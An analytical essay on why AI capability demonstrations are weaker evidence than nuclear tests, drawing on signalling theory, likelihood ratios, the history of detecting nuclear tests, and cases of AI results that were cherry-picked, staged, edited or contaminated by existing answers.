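# Why AI capability demonstrations are weaker signals than nuclear tests

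## What makes a demonstration convincing

When a government tests a nuclear weapon, other governments can learn something about the weapon's power, whether or not the testing government wants them to. Competitors and foreign states can similarly learn about an artificial intelligence (AI) system when a company publishes a striking result from it or puts it on sale. Both events are demonstrations, meaning public showings of what a technology can do, whether by a test, a result, a product release or a staged event. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, notes that experts and officials regularly compare advanced AI with the early atomic bomb. AI demonstrations are weaker signals than nuclear tests, but the comparison can lead people to assume that rivals can interpret both with equal confidence.

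Whether a demonstration is convincing depends on how evidence works between parties who have reasons to mislead each other. Economists and political scientists have studied this since about 1970, and much of their theory concerns signals, which are acts or statements from which others infer something they cannot see directly. A job applicant's degree is a signal to an employer, and a troop movement is a signal to a neighbouring country.

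### Capability, intent and resolve

Someone watching a rival's demonstration wants to know what the rival can do (capability), what it plans to do (intent) and how much it would risk to get its way (resolve). An observer with good evidence of one may still know little about the other two.

States that misjudge each other's strength can end up at war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys resources they could share under a settlement. In one of his examples, two states dispute $100, and a war would cost each $20. If both feel certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no division of the $100 gives both sides that much. They could correct their estimates by sharing what they know, but a state may gain by exaggerating its strength to win concessions, or by hiding it to keep the advantage of surprise. Its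 rival knows this, and so has reason to doubt what it says.

Russia's leaders entered 1904 almost certain that they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty, provided it attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much a decade of reform had improved its army. Fearon explains that Japan could not usefully share this information, because the Russians had no reason to believe a Japanese boast, and revealing how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

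In July 1914, Germany misjudged Russia's resolve. The Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning made little impression in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Meanwhile, the German chancellor disguised his own government's intent by pretending to go along with British proposals for a mediation conference, because open support for Austria's plans would have made Germany look like the aggressor.

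*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay, applies Fearon's argument to a race for AI that surpasses humans. It emphasizes the difficulty of ensuring that agreements are kept more than hidden information, but counts both as causes of a possible pre-emptive war.

Evidence about capability sometimes also bears on intent. In a 2013 article in *International Security*, Yarhi-Milo describes the view that states should judge an adversary's intentions partly by its armaments, especially when it makes a large change such as a unilateral cut. A state that scraps its bombers makes bombing harder for itself. A growing arsenal is more ambiguous, since frightened states arm as well as aggressive ones. Other work covers signals of intent in AI policy, including a brief by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), but the comparison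 with nuclear tests is mainly about capability.

### Cheap talk, costly signals and indices

Economists call a statement cheap talk when making it does not directly affect anyone's payoff. Such talk can still be informative. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine an employer filling one demanding job and one easy job, and an applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability. If an able Sally would be bored in the easy job and a less able Sally would be miserable in the demanding one, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and nobody can easily monitor how well she does it, she will want it and say she is able whether or not she is, so the employer learns nothing by asking.

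Rival states usually have reason to mislead each other. Fearon shows that if a state loses nothing by announcing what it would fight for, a rational opponent will generally make the same demand whatever it hears. AI developers' claims are not much more credible, because a company that wants customers, investors or a reputation for leadership would like others to think its system is powerful whether or not it is.

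A costly signal is one way to convince an observer, because sending it would be too expensive for anyone who lacks the quality it signals. The standard example is education, which the economist Michael Spence modeled in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his model, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, and the employer cannot tell them apart. A given amount of education, y, costs the less able workers y and the more able workers y/2, counting effort and time as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain level of education and 1 to everyone else.

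If that level is 1.5, a less able worker who studied would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the wage of 1 available without studying. An able worker who studied would end up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. So only the able study, and the employer's belief about degrees turns out to be correct, even though education in this model need not make anyone more productive. Spence calls the assumption that signalling costs fall as ability rises critical. Without it, everyone would make the same choice about education, and a degree would not distinguish able workers from less able ones.

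Fearon applied the same logic to international politics. His later article, *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), separates two ways of making a threat or promise believable. Leaders can sink costs by incurring them up front, for instance by mobilising troops, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for abandoning. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds instalment costs, which the sender must keep incurring in future (such as the upkeep of a nuclear base abroad), and reducible costs, which the sender incurs at once but can offset by keeping its word. In Quek's experiments, all four made a sender more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did when the costs were low. So the size of the cost can matter a good deal when a sender is trying to show resolve, because unresolved senders are less willing to bear it.

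An actor can often demonstrate a capability with an index, which is better evidence than a signal. The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished the two in a 1970 book. Jack Snyder's *Robert Jervis* (2000) describes a signal as something an actor can send "on the cheap", and an index as something too costly, or too integral to what the actor is, to fake. Spence borrowed the terms and used "index" for traits that an applicant cannot alter, such as age. For weapons and machines, the most useful definition is narrower. An index is evidence physically tied to a quality, which makes it hard to produce without having that quality.

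A person who lifts a 150-kilogram barbell in front of witnesses who have weighed it gives them an index of strength. The lift takes a strong person little effort, and no amount of money would let a weak person do it. A degree is different, since a less able student with enough money and patience might still get one. Snyder remarks that Jervis's pair is now commonly called "cheap talk" and "costly signals", but those names blur the difference between what a pretender would be unwilling to do and what they would be unable to do.

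### How far evidence should move a belief

A single number puts all of this on one scale. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the capability is real than if it is not. An observer starts with some belief, expressed as odds, and multiplies:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the capability is real ÷ probability of the evidence if it is not)

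Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has some capability, which is odds of 0.25 to 1. It then sees evidence that would appear with probability 0.95 if the capability were real and 0.001 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 950, so the new odds are 237.5 to 1, a probability of about 99.6%. If the two probabilities were instead 0.9 and 0.3, the ratio would be only 3 and the new odds 0.75 to 1. That is a probability of about 43%, so the government should still think the rival probably lacks the capability.

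A "weaker signal", from here on, means one with a lower likelihood ratio. The event itself may be no less true, impressive or alarming.

Nearly all the difference between those two cases comes from the chance of seeing the evidence when the capability is absent. In the weak case, raising the chance that a capable rival produces the evidence from 0.9 to 1 would raise belief only from 43% to 45%. Lowering the chance that a rival without the capability produces it from 0.3 to 0.03 would raise belief to 88%. An observer judging a demonstration should therefore focus less on how well it went than on whether a rival without the capability could have staged it.

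The ratio also distinguishes how strong the evidence is from how confident people end up. A sceptic who starts at 1% and sees the strong evidence finishes at about 91%. Someone who starts at 80% and sees the weak evidence finishes at 92%. They end up almost equally confident, although the sceptic has learned far more.

Weak evidence can add up. Seven independent items with a ratio of 3 would together outweigh the single item with a ratio of 950. But several demonstrations by one sender will often not be independent, because if the sender found a way to fake or exaggerate the first, the same trick may account for the rest.

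### Why expense is not enough

Expense raises the likelihood ratio only to the extent that it keeps out senders who lack the quality being demonstrated. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a launch event for a new AI system. Any competitor with $100 million could hold the same event with a worse system, so the spending is poor evidence of the system's quality, although it is good evidence that the company has money. The spending might also show that the company believes in its product, but a desperate company might spend the money too.

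Spence's arithmetic shows the same thing more exactly. Any required level of education between 1 and 2 separates his two groups perfectly, so the employer learns as much at 1.1 as at 1.9, though the education costs able workers 0.55 at the lower level and 0.95 at the higher. If education cost the less able as little as it costs the able, a level of 1.5 would cost everyone 0.75. Both groups would find that worth reaching, and the employer could no longer use the degree to tell them apart. Lifting a barbell is the opposite case, because it takes the lifter little effort and is very hard to explain away.

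Senders also choose when to disclose what they know, and that choice affects how convincing a demonstration is. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) shows how, using a model of AI laboratories. It opens with Anthropic's disclosure in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The public learned of a hazard and also that Anthropic had built a model able to find it. The head of OpenAI, a competitor, called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

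In the model a laboratory holds verifiable evidence of a danger and decides whether to publish it. The warning proves only the danger, but dangerous findings turn up more often in advanced projects, so a competitor can infer something about the laboratory's progress too. Advanced laboratories have more to lose if the competitor speeds up in response. They therefore keep quiet more often, and a rational competitor allows for that. If q is the share of advanced laboratories among those with a dangerous finding, and advanced and less advanced laboratories publish at rates z<sub>H</sub> and z<sub>L</sub>, then the share of published warnings that come from advanced laboratories is

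qz<sub>H</sub> ÷ (qz<sub>H</sub> + (1 − q)z<sub>L</sub>)

To use invented numbers again, if half the laboratories with such findings are advanced, and they publish 20% of the time while the others publish 40%, only a third of warnings come from an advanced laboratory. An announcement can therefore be conclusive evidence of a hazard but rather weak evidence of who is ahead, so it is important to state precisely which capability the evidence is supposed to establish.

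### Four claimed differences

The case for treating AI demonstrations as weaker signals than nuclear tests rests on four claims.

- A developer can choose which of its system's attempts outsiders see, or stage a feat that the system did not perform unaided, whereas a government cannot turn a failed device into a nuclear explosion by presenting it well.
- A nuclear explosion leaves physical traces that other states can collect for themselves, as British and American aircraft did with paper filters after a Soviet test in Kazakhstan, while a new AI capability leaves no such trace.
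- Rivals can soon imitate an AI system, so that a lead which was real on the day of the demonstration may not last.
- An AI demonstration gives away more of the methods behind it than a nuclear test does.

The Modern War Institute essay directly supports the claim about traces. It says that nothing like those filters is likely to exist for the first AI that surpasses humans. It also treats open-source development as a break with the atomic age, which is relevant to imitation.

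Only some of these weaknesses affect the likelihood ratio for capability. Selection and staging make it more likely that a developer without the capability could produce the same demonstration, and the lack of a physical trace removes one way to detect this. Imitation does not affect the ratio, but because of it a rival may be quite sure that a system worked as shown and still not know who will be ahead in a year. The leaking of methods matters mainly because it affects what developers choose to show. A developer that expects a demonstration to teach its competitors something has a reason to show less than it can do, which also makes its silence hard to interpret.

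## What a nuclear test proves and what it leaves open

A large nuclear explosion is close to a perfect index, because no government can produce one without a working nuclear device. Conventional explosives are the only plausible substitute, but matching a 10-kiloton test would take about 10,000 tonnes of TNT, and the blast would leave none of the radioactive products of a nuclear reaction. Other governments can also record a test with their own instruments, so they need not rely on the tester's account. The evidence is weaker when an explosion is very small, when nobody admits to it, or when the tester claims something an explosion alone cannot establish.

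### How outsiders detect a test

Most nuclear tests have taken place underground, where they are detected mainly with seismometers. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions and mainly produces compressional waves, which move the ground back and forth along their path. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other and produce relatively stronger shear waves, which move the ground sideways. Seismologists compare the strength of the two kinds of wave to tell explosions from earthquakes, and use the arrival times at several stations to work out the event's location and depth.

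The strength of the waves gives an estimate of the yield, which is the energy the device released. For explosions in hard rock at the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, seismologists have used roughly this formula:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log<sub>10</sub>(yield in kilotons)

A one-kiloton explosion has a seismic magnitude of about 4.45, and a ten-kiloton explosion 5.2. Because the scale is logarithmic, an error of 0.2 changes the estimated yield by a factor of almost two. The rock beneath the American test site in Nevada also absorbs more of the energy, so the same yield registers about 0.3 to 0.4 lower there. An analyst who applied a Nevada formula to a Soviet test would overestimate its yield by a factor of about three. In the 1980s, this problem contributed to a dispute over whether the Soviet Union was breaking a treaty limit of 150 kilotons.

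Seismic waves can show that something exploded, but not whether the explosion was nuclear, which radioactive material can confirm. Explosions in the atmosphere scatter radioactive particles, and underground explosions may leak noble gases such as xenon, which can seep through cracks because they hardly react with the surrounding rock. North Korea's first test, in 2006, was unusually small, but American intelligence agencies confirmed it from radioactivity in air samples, according to *Deterrence and the Handicap Principle* (Rabinowitz, 2010). Satellites can photograph drilling and tunnelling at a test site. Some also carry light sensors, because a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces a double flash. The shock wave briefly hides the fireball, then becomes transparent as it cools.

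The CTBTO, the organisation set up to prepare for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, has the largest public monitoring network. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions and opened for signature in 1996, but it has not entered into force. The network has 293 certified stations out of a planned 321, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Of these, 155 are seismic, 73 collect radioactive material, and the rest listen for sound waves in the oceans or very low-frequency sound in the air. According to Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and it detected all six tests that North Korea has declared.

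### The Soviet test of 1949

The Soviet Union did not intend its first nuclear test, on 29 August 1949, as a demonstration. Its leaders wanted to keep it secret so the United States would have no reason to speed up its own programme. Burr (2009) used declassified documents to reconstruct how the Americans found out.

On 3 September, an American WB-29 weather aircraft flew from Japan to Alaska carrying filters to catch radioactive debris. When it landed, technicians found traces of radioactivity on them. This was the 112th alert from the American detection system. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111, so an analyst had good reason at that point to doubt that this one meant a bomb.

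The later evidence was much harder to dismiss. Further flights collected more samples, and British aircraft found debris north of Scotland after the US alerted Britain. The US Navy found traces of it in rainwater it had been secretly collecting in Alaska and Washington, D.C. Tracerlab, a private contractor, and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory analysed the samples separately. The analysts concluded that a plutonium bomb had exploded between 27 and 30 August. Weather records helped them trace the radioactive air back towards its source.

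This evidence overcame a strong prior belief. American intelligence analysts had thought the Soviet Union would most probably get the bomb in mid-1953, and a CIA office repeated that estimate on 20 September. Three days later, President Truman announced that "an atomic explosion occurred in the U.S.S.R." Moscow did not acknowledge the test. The Soviet news agency suggested the West had detected construction blasting, and insisted that the Soviet Union had known the secret of the bomb since 1947.

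The Americans therefore learned about a capability that the Soviet government was trying to hide. The Soviet government did not choose what evidence to release and did not know that the Americans could collect it. Such evidence has a considerable advantage over a demonstration in which the sender controls everything the audience sees.

### The price of testing as a signal

Physical evidence can establish that a device worked, but not why a government would conduct a test that it expects other countries to punish. Rabinowitz, in a paper for Tel Aviv University, argues that the punishment is part of what makes a test useful. The argument draws on the biologist Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle, which holds that animals can advertise their quality through displays that are difficult to produce. A large tail is a burden to a peacock, so a bird that thrives with one is probably healthy.

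Testing carried heavier consequences after 1996, when the UN General Assembly adopted the test-ban treaty with 158 votes in favour. India nevertheless conducted five tests in May 1998. Some 14 countries took measures against India and Pakistan, and American sanctions covered aid, military sales and bank credit. Pakistan tested later the same month, even though President Clinton had telephoned its prime minister five times and offered foreign aid and undelivered F-16 fighters. Pakistan's finance minister had warned that sanctions would cripple the economy. Rabinowitz concludes that by accepting such losses, India, Pakistan and later North Korea made their deterrents more credible.

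The penalties for testing add almost nothing to the evidence of capability, since a government without a device could not test even if it were willing to accept them. Accepting them might be evidence of resolve, but only if they would have deterred a less resolved government. That is doubtful, because the penalties shrank quickly. Washington began easing its sanctions within months and lifted the last of them in 2001. Within four months of its 2006 test, North Korea reached a deal that promised it energy aid and cash and did not mention its existing weapons.

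Rabinowitz takes these outcomes as proof that testing was worthwhile. But if governments expect punishment to be brief, testing also attracts less resolute ones, and Pakistan's leaders expected commercial pressures to weaken the sanctions. Testing can also make a government more popular at home. In one poll, 97% of Pakistani respondents approved of their country's tests, and a government might accept sanctions for that popularity without being willing to risk much in a war. The paper also examines only states that tested, so it cannot show whether they became more credible than similar states that did not test.

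### Hydrogen bombs and misleading descriptions

Britain's Grapple tests of 1957 are the best evidence that a country can stage a misleading nuclear test. Britain wanted to show that it had a hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion sets off a second stage where hydrogen isotopes fuse. The first Grapple device, exploded over the Pacific in May, had two stages but yielded only about 300 kilotons, well short of the megaton (1,000 kilotons) its designers wanted. Orange Herald, exploded two weeks later, yielded about 720 kilotons. It was the largest of the first round's three explosions, but essentially all its energy came from fission.

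British newspapers hailed the tests as hydrogen bomb explosions, and the government kept the truth about Orange Herald secret for decades. Britain did not get a megaton yield from a two-stage device until November, when one produced about 1.8 megatons.

Orange Herald was overwhelming evidence that Britain could build an extremely powerful weapon, but much weaker evidence that it had a working hydrogen bomb. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer gave a yield of that size a probability of 0.9 if Britain had mastered the two-stage design and 0.45 if it had not. The likelihood ratio would be only 2. Debris could have helped a foreign government tell the designs apart, but newspaper readers had no access to it. The difference mattered militarily because Orange Herald used a large amount of scarce enriched uranium and its design could not easily reach several megatons.

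Later claims raise similar doubts. India said one of its 1998 devices was a hydrogen bomb and had yielded 43 kilotons. American data suggested that both India and Pakistan had overstated their yields, and experts still dispute whether the Indian device worked as designed. North Korea claimed a hydrogen bomb test in January 2016, but outsiders estimated the yield at around 10 kilotons, which is very small for such a weapon. Most estimates for its September 2017 test exceed 100 kilotons. That is consistent with a hydrogen bomb, but Orange Herald showed that fission can also produce such a yield.

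### Very small or unacknowledged explosions

On 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite detected a double flash over the southern Indian Ocean that resembled a nuclear test of about 3 kilotons. No government claimed it, and suspicion fell on Israel and South Africa. Vela satellites had recorded dozens of earlier double flashes from real tests, so a nuclear explosion was the natural explanation. But the satellite's two light sensors did not agree in the usual way, and American aircraft sent to collect debris found none. In 1980, a panel of scientists convened by the White House concluded that the flash was probably not nuclear and suggested that a small meteoroid might have struck the satellite. Many intelligence analysts disagreed, and the dispute continues. After the Soviet test of 1949, by contrast, aircraft filters, rainwater and laboratory analysis had all indicated a nuclear explosion.

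A more recent dispute is about explosions that may be too small for the monitoring network to identify. In October 2025, President Trump said that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In February 2026, State Department official Thomas DiNanno accused China of conducting a secret test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American testing.

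American officials gave the event a magnitude of about 2.75. By comparison, the ten known tests at China's Lop Nur site between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026). Floyd (2026) confirmed in a second statement that the treaty network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, but said that these data alone could not establish the cause. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) points out that the coordinates Floyd gave lie well over 100 kilometres from the test site.

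NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found relatively strong compressional waves, as an explosion would produce. It warned that an earthquake can look similar when only one good station records it, and would neither confirm nor refute the allegation that China conducted a nuclear test at Lop Nur in 2020. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared satellite images of the site's northern tunnels from March and June 2020 and saw no significant change, but a test might have happened elsewhere on the site or left nothing visible.

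DiNanno alleged that China had muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. A magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to a yield of about 5 tonnes under the formula for hard rock, though seismologists fitted that formula to much larger explosions. Liang cites a National Academies of Sciences report that found decoupling in rock could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. An explosion of roughly 100 to 200 tonnes might therefore have produced the signal. In salt, where the largest recorded reduction is a factor of 70, the yield could have been nearly 400 tonnes.

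The signal is consistent with a hidden test, but small seismic events are common in the region. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) reprocessed the network's data for a wide area around Lop Nur by comparing new signals with recordings of earlier events, and found 30 events over three days, 12 of them on 22 June. Most happened during the day and in places already known for such activity, which suggests mining and other industrial work. Kitov did not identify any of them as a nuclear test.

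The public evidence is therefore only slightly more likely if China conducted a test than if it did not. It should raise an observer's suspicion somewhat, but an observer who began by thinking a test unlikely should probably still think so. The lack of clear evidence does not rule out a test, since a competently hidden one would also leave few traces. American officials may have better evidence that they have not published.

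The same difficulty affects American accusations against Russia. In an earlier report, the State Department said that Russia had failed to keep to the American standard for a testing halt, but admitted that it did not know how many prohibited tests Russia had conducted, "if any", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*. The dispute is partly about what counts as a test. The United States says that the treaty forbids any experiment with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however little energy it releases. Rodgers and Bermudez argue that the treaty lacks an agreed definition, but Liang writes that its negotiators all shared the American understanding.

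Better instruments may reduce the uncertainty. In September 2026, the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). The treaty also provides ways to resolve disputed claims, including on-site inspections, but these will be available only if it enters into force, which requires nine more ratifications.

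Very small tests, for which the evidence is weakest, also have limited military uses and would teach the tester the least. According to the National Academies report, explosions below 100 tons could help a state check the safety of its weapons or develop simple low-yield designs, while larger tests can support more advanced designs.

### Numbers, delivery and will

Even an undisputed test shows only that a state had at least one device that worked. After the 1949 test, US Air Force intelligence estimated that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States. But Burr notes that Soviet forces could have delivered very few such weapons even at the end of 1951, and large-scale production started only in 1953. Debris from the test gave the Americans good evidence about the explosion, but they still had to guess at the size of the arsenal.

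A device that works in a test may still be far too large to use as a weapon. The United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen device in 1952. It yielded about 10 megatons but weighed more than 70 tonnes and depended on refrigeration equipment. A state can also demonstrate delivery, as China did in 1966 when it launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead that exploded at a test site. That test was risky and unusual, and it still did not show how many such missiles China had.

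A test also does not show when a government would use its weapons. A government that accepts sanctions in order to test has shown that it will bear them, but using a nuclear weapon against a rival that can retaliate is far riskier.

States can also persuade others that they have nuclear weapons without testing. Israel has never publicly acknowledged having any or openly tested one, but Rabinowitz notes that outsiders widely regard its deterrent as credible. Their evidence includes photographs and descriptions of the Dimona nuclear site that a former technician, Mordechai Vanunu, gave to a British newspaper in 1986. Experts also think that a state with enough fissile material could build a simple bomb and be fairly confident that it would work. The United States had never tested the design of the uranium bomb it dropped on Hiroshima. A test is therefore strong evidence that a state has a working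 device, but the absence of a test is only weak evidence that it has none.

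## How AI demonstrations can be selected or staged

A weak AI system may occasionally do something remarkable, so its developer can keep trying until it does and publish only that success. A government without a nuclear device cannot do the same, because every attempted test would fail. An AI developer can also mislead its audience by choosing the task after seeing what works, helping the system, editing the recording, or using test questions whose answers the system has already seen. Developers can do most of this without saying anything false, and sometimes without intending to mislead.

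### The best of many attempts

Suppose a system succeeds at some kind of task with probability p, and its developer makes n independent attempts. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

At p = 2% and n = 200, this is about 98%. Even 35 attempts give the developer slightly better than even odds.

Suppose a weak AI system succeeds at a task 2% of the time and a much stronger one succeeds half the time. If a developer makes one attempt and publishes the result whatever it is, the strong system is 25 times as likely to produce a success. An observer who thought there was a 20% chance that the system was strong should raise that to 86% after seeing a success. But if the developer makes 200 attempts and shows one success, the strong system is only 1.02 times as likely to produce one, so the observer should stay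 at about 20%, even though the success may look exactly the same. Publishing all 200 results would show which system it was, since the weak one would succeed about 4 times and the strong one about 100 times.

Selection can also inflate a score. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which people compare answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. To measure the advantage, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so luck could easily explain the gap, but a company that published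 only the higher score would have gained several places without improving its model. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes in the same ranking.

### Choosing the task afterwards

A developer can also try many tasks and build its demonstration around the ones that work. One source of tasks is the set of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom's website lists more than 1,200 of them, of which over 600 remain unsolved. Specialists have failed to solve some of these for decades, while others have attracted hardly any attention. The mathematician Terence Tao told Quanta Magazine, in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), that AI models excel at searching long lists for the easy problems, work he called "tedious and thankless".

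In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved Erdős problem 281. Tao called this "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. But Tao (2026) also pointed to a new database that recorded failures as well as successes, and put the true success rate at only one or two percent. At that rate, trying 600 problems would still produce 6 to 12 solutions. Someone who heard only about the solutions might wrongly think the system could solve most problems of this kind.

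The best-documented case from 2026 raises the same difficulty with more important problems. On 1 August, OpenAI released results from Astra, a model not yet on sale, on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), all ten came with machine-checked proofs, in which a computer program can verify every step. A month later, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reported a test in which outsiders chose the problems. Bloom picked 68 that he considered difficult and important, and Epoch AI, a research institute, gave each of five models one attempt per problem with a budget of $300. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

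The two results are not directly comparable. Bloom's problems may have been harder, OpenAI may have spent far more on each of its own, and the budget had to cover writing a machine-checked proof as well as finding an argument. The 3% score does not cast doubt on any of OpenAI's ten proofs, but a list of ten successes could come from a system that solves most such problems or from one that solves a few in a hundred. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) criticizes AI companies for disclosing little about the experiments behind their most impressive results. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator".

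Their data also show that the formula for repeated attempts can mislead, because attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. In further trials with larger budgets, Astra solved three more problems. It solved one of the original two in all six attempts and the other in all four. But 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems all failed. If each attempt had had an independent 3% chance, about five should have succeeded. A developer looking for a striking result will therefore often do better to try a new problem than to retry an old one.

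### When one success is enough

For some purposes, the failures hardly matter. At $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, an important mathematical result costs about $10,000, which Adamczewski and Bloom suggest may be modest. The computer rejects the failed proofs, so nobody has to read them, and the successful proof is as valid as if the model had found it on the first attempt. The same applies to searching a rival's software for weaknesses, because an attacker may need only one and can often test whether it works.

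Whether a system that rarely succeeds is useful depends on how cheaply people can recognise its successes. If it produces 200 plausible plans for new materials and 4 of them are good, someone may have to make and test all 200 materials. The cost of making and testing the failures could then easily exceed the value of the successes.

One success is much weaker evidence when people need a system to work every time. A robot with a 95% chance of completing each step of a job will get through 20 independent steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. In TechNews' *人型機器人影片爆紅背後的迷思，專家：能跳舞不代表能做事* (2026), a Taiwanese article about popular videos of humanoid robots, Agility Robotics co-founder Jonathan Hurst warns that such clips do not show that a robot can do a task reliably and repeatedly in a real environment. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 100 attempts, an observer would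 need to see about 300 attempts in a row without a failure, which even an unedited two-minute video cannot show.

A rival therefore has to decide which capability it is worried about before it can judge a published success. The same success might be strong evidence that a developer can occasionally find a serious software flaw, but very weak evidence that it can run a dependable army of robots.

### Human help and editing

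In December 2023, Google published a video in which its Gemini model appeared to talk with a person and respond to what it saw on camera. According to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*, the model had received still images and typed prompts. In one scene, a person squeezes a rubber duck and Gemini seems to work out from the squeak what the duck is made of, but Google had told the model in writing that the duck squeaked. In another, Gemini seems to invent a geography game, but Google had explained the game in the typed prompt and given examples of right and wrong answers.

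In its note under the video, Google said that it had reduced delays and shortened the model's answers, but not that the model was not receiving video or audio. The video was reasonable evidence that Gemini could interpret pictures, but almost no evidence that it could hold a live conversation about what was happening in front of it, because none of its answers came from such a conversation.

A hidden operator can make a demonstration equally weak evidence that a machine works on its own. In the late 1970s, an American company called Quasar Industries advertised a household robot, Klatu, that could supposedly mow the lawn, wash dishes and teach children French. People kept asking AI researchers at Carnegie Mellon University why Quasar's speech recognition was so much better than theirs, so four of them went to see the robot in a Pittsburgh department store. About ten feet from it, a man in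 a blue suit held his hand to his mouth and muttered into it whenever the robot talked. The story appears in an article on robot publicity by 斯马克开源 (2026), *2027——人形机器人“电影宣发”大撞车之年*.

Remote control is not deceptive if the audience knows about it, and it can be useful for collecting data. Faraday Future used it in October 2026 when an $89,000 humanoid robot met visitors in a New York park, according to IBTimes UK's *An $89K AI Robot Is Learning to Interact With Humans in NYC* (2026). But viewers often cannot tell whether a person is controlling a robot. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) examined ten videos from robot makers that month. Three came with a statement that the robot was acting autonomously, and five gave no indication either way. Someone may have been steering the robots in those five videos, but the lack of a label does not prove it.

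Human help can be difficult to assess even when a company discloses it. TechSpot reports that during OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, researchers passed useful ideas between groups of AI agents. An outsider can hardly tell how far the agents would have got without that help.

### Answers that already existed

AI models learn from enormous collections of text, which may include a test's questions and answers. Researchers call this contamination. A weak model trained on the answers may score as well as a strong one that works them out, so a high score does little to distinguish the two.

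In October 2025, OpenAI staff mistook existing solutions for new ones. The first post, on 12 October, was a joke that GPT-5 had "solved" an Erdős problem by realising that someone else had solved it 20 years earlier. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke then reported that the model had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, turned this into an announcement that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

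Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that he did not know about, and "open" on his website meant only that he knew of no solution. The post disappeared and OpenAI staff who had promoted it apologised, according to *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025). The following month, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) accurately described the achievement as finding previously published solutions. This was not contamination in the usual sense, because GPT-5 had searched for the answers, but the announcement was misleading for the same reason, which is that the solutions already existed.

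More careful claims can have the same problem. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts at least 57 Erdős results that AI produced without significant human involvement and for which nobody has found comparable earlier work. In at least 24 other cases, someone found comparable earlier work only afterwards. So about three in ten of the results that might at first have seemed new had some precedent, although the AI's argument may still have been different.

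Contamination cannot explain all of AI's success in mathematics. The First Proof project used problems that its contributors had solved but never published. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in the project's second round, expert referees passed at least one AI answer on 7 of the 10 problems. The organisers ran the four competing systems, so no developer could choose which answers to submit.

### Showing a different system from the one on sale

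A developer may also demonstrate one version of a system and release another. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model could solve more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's difficult mathematics test. The next-best model had solved 2%. The released version of o3 solved only about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, according to Candid.Technology.

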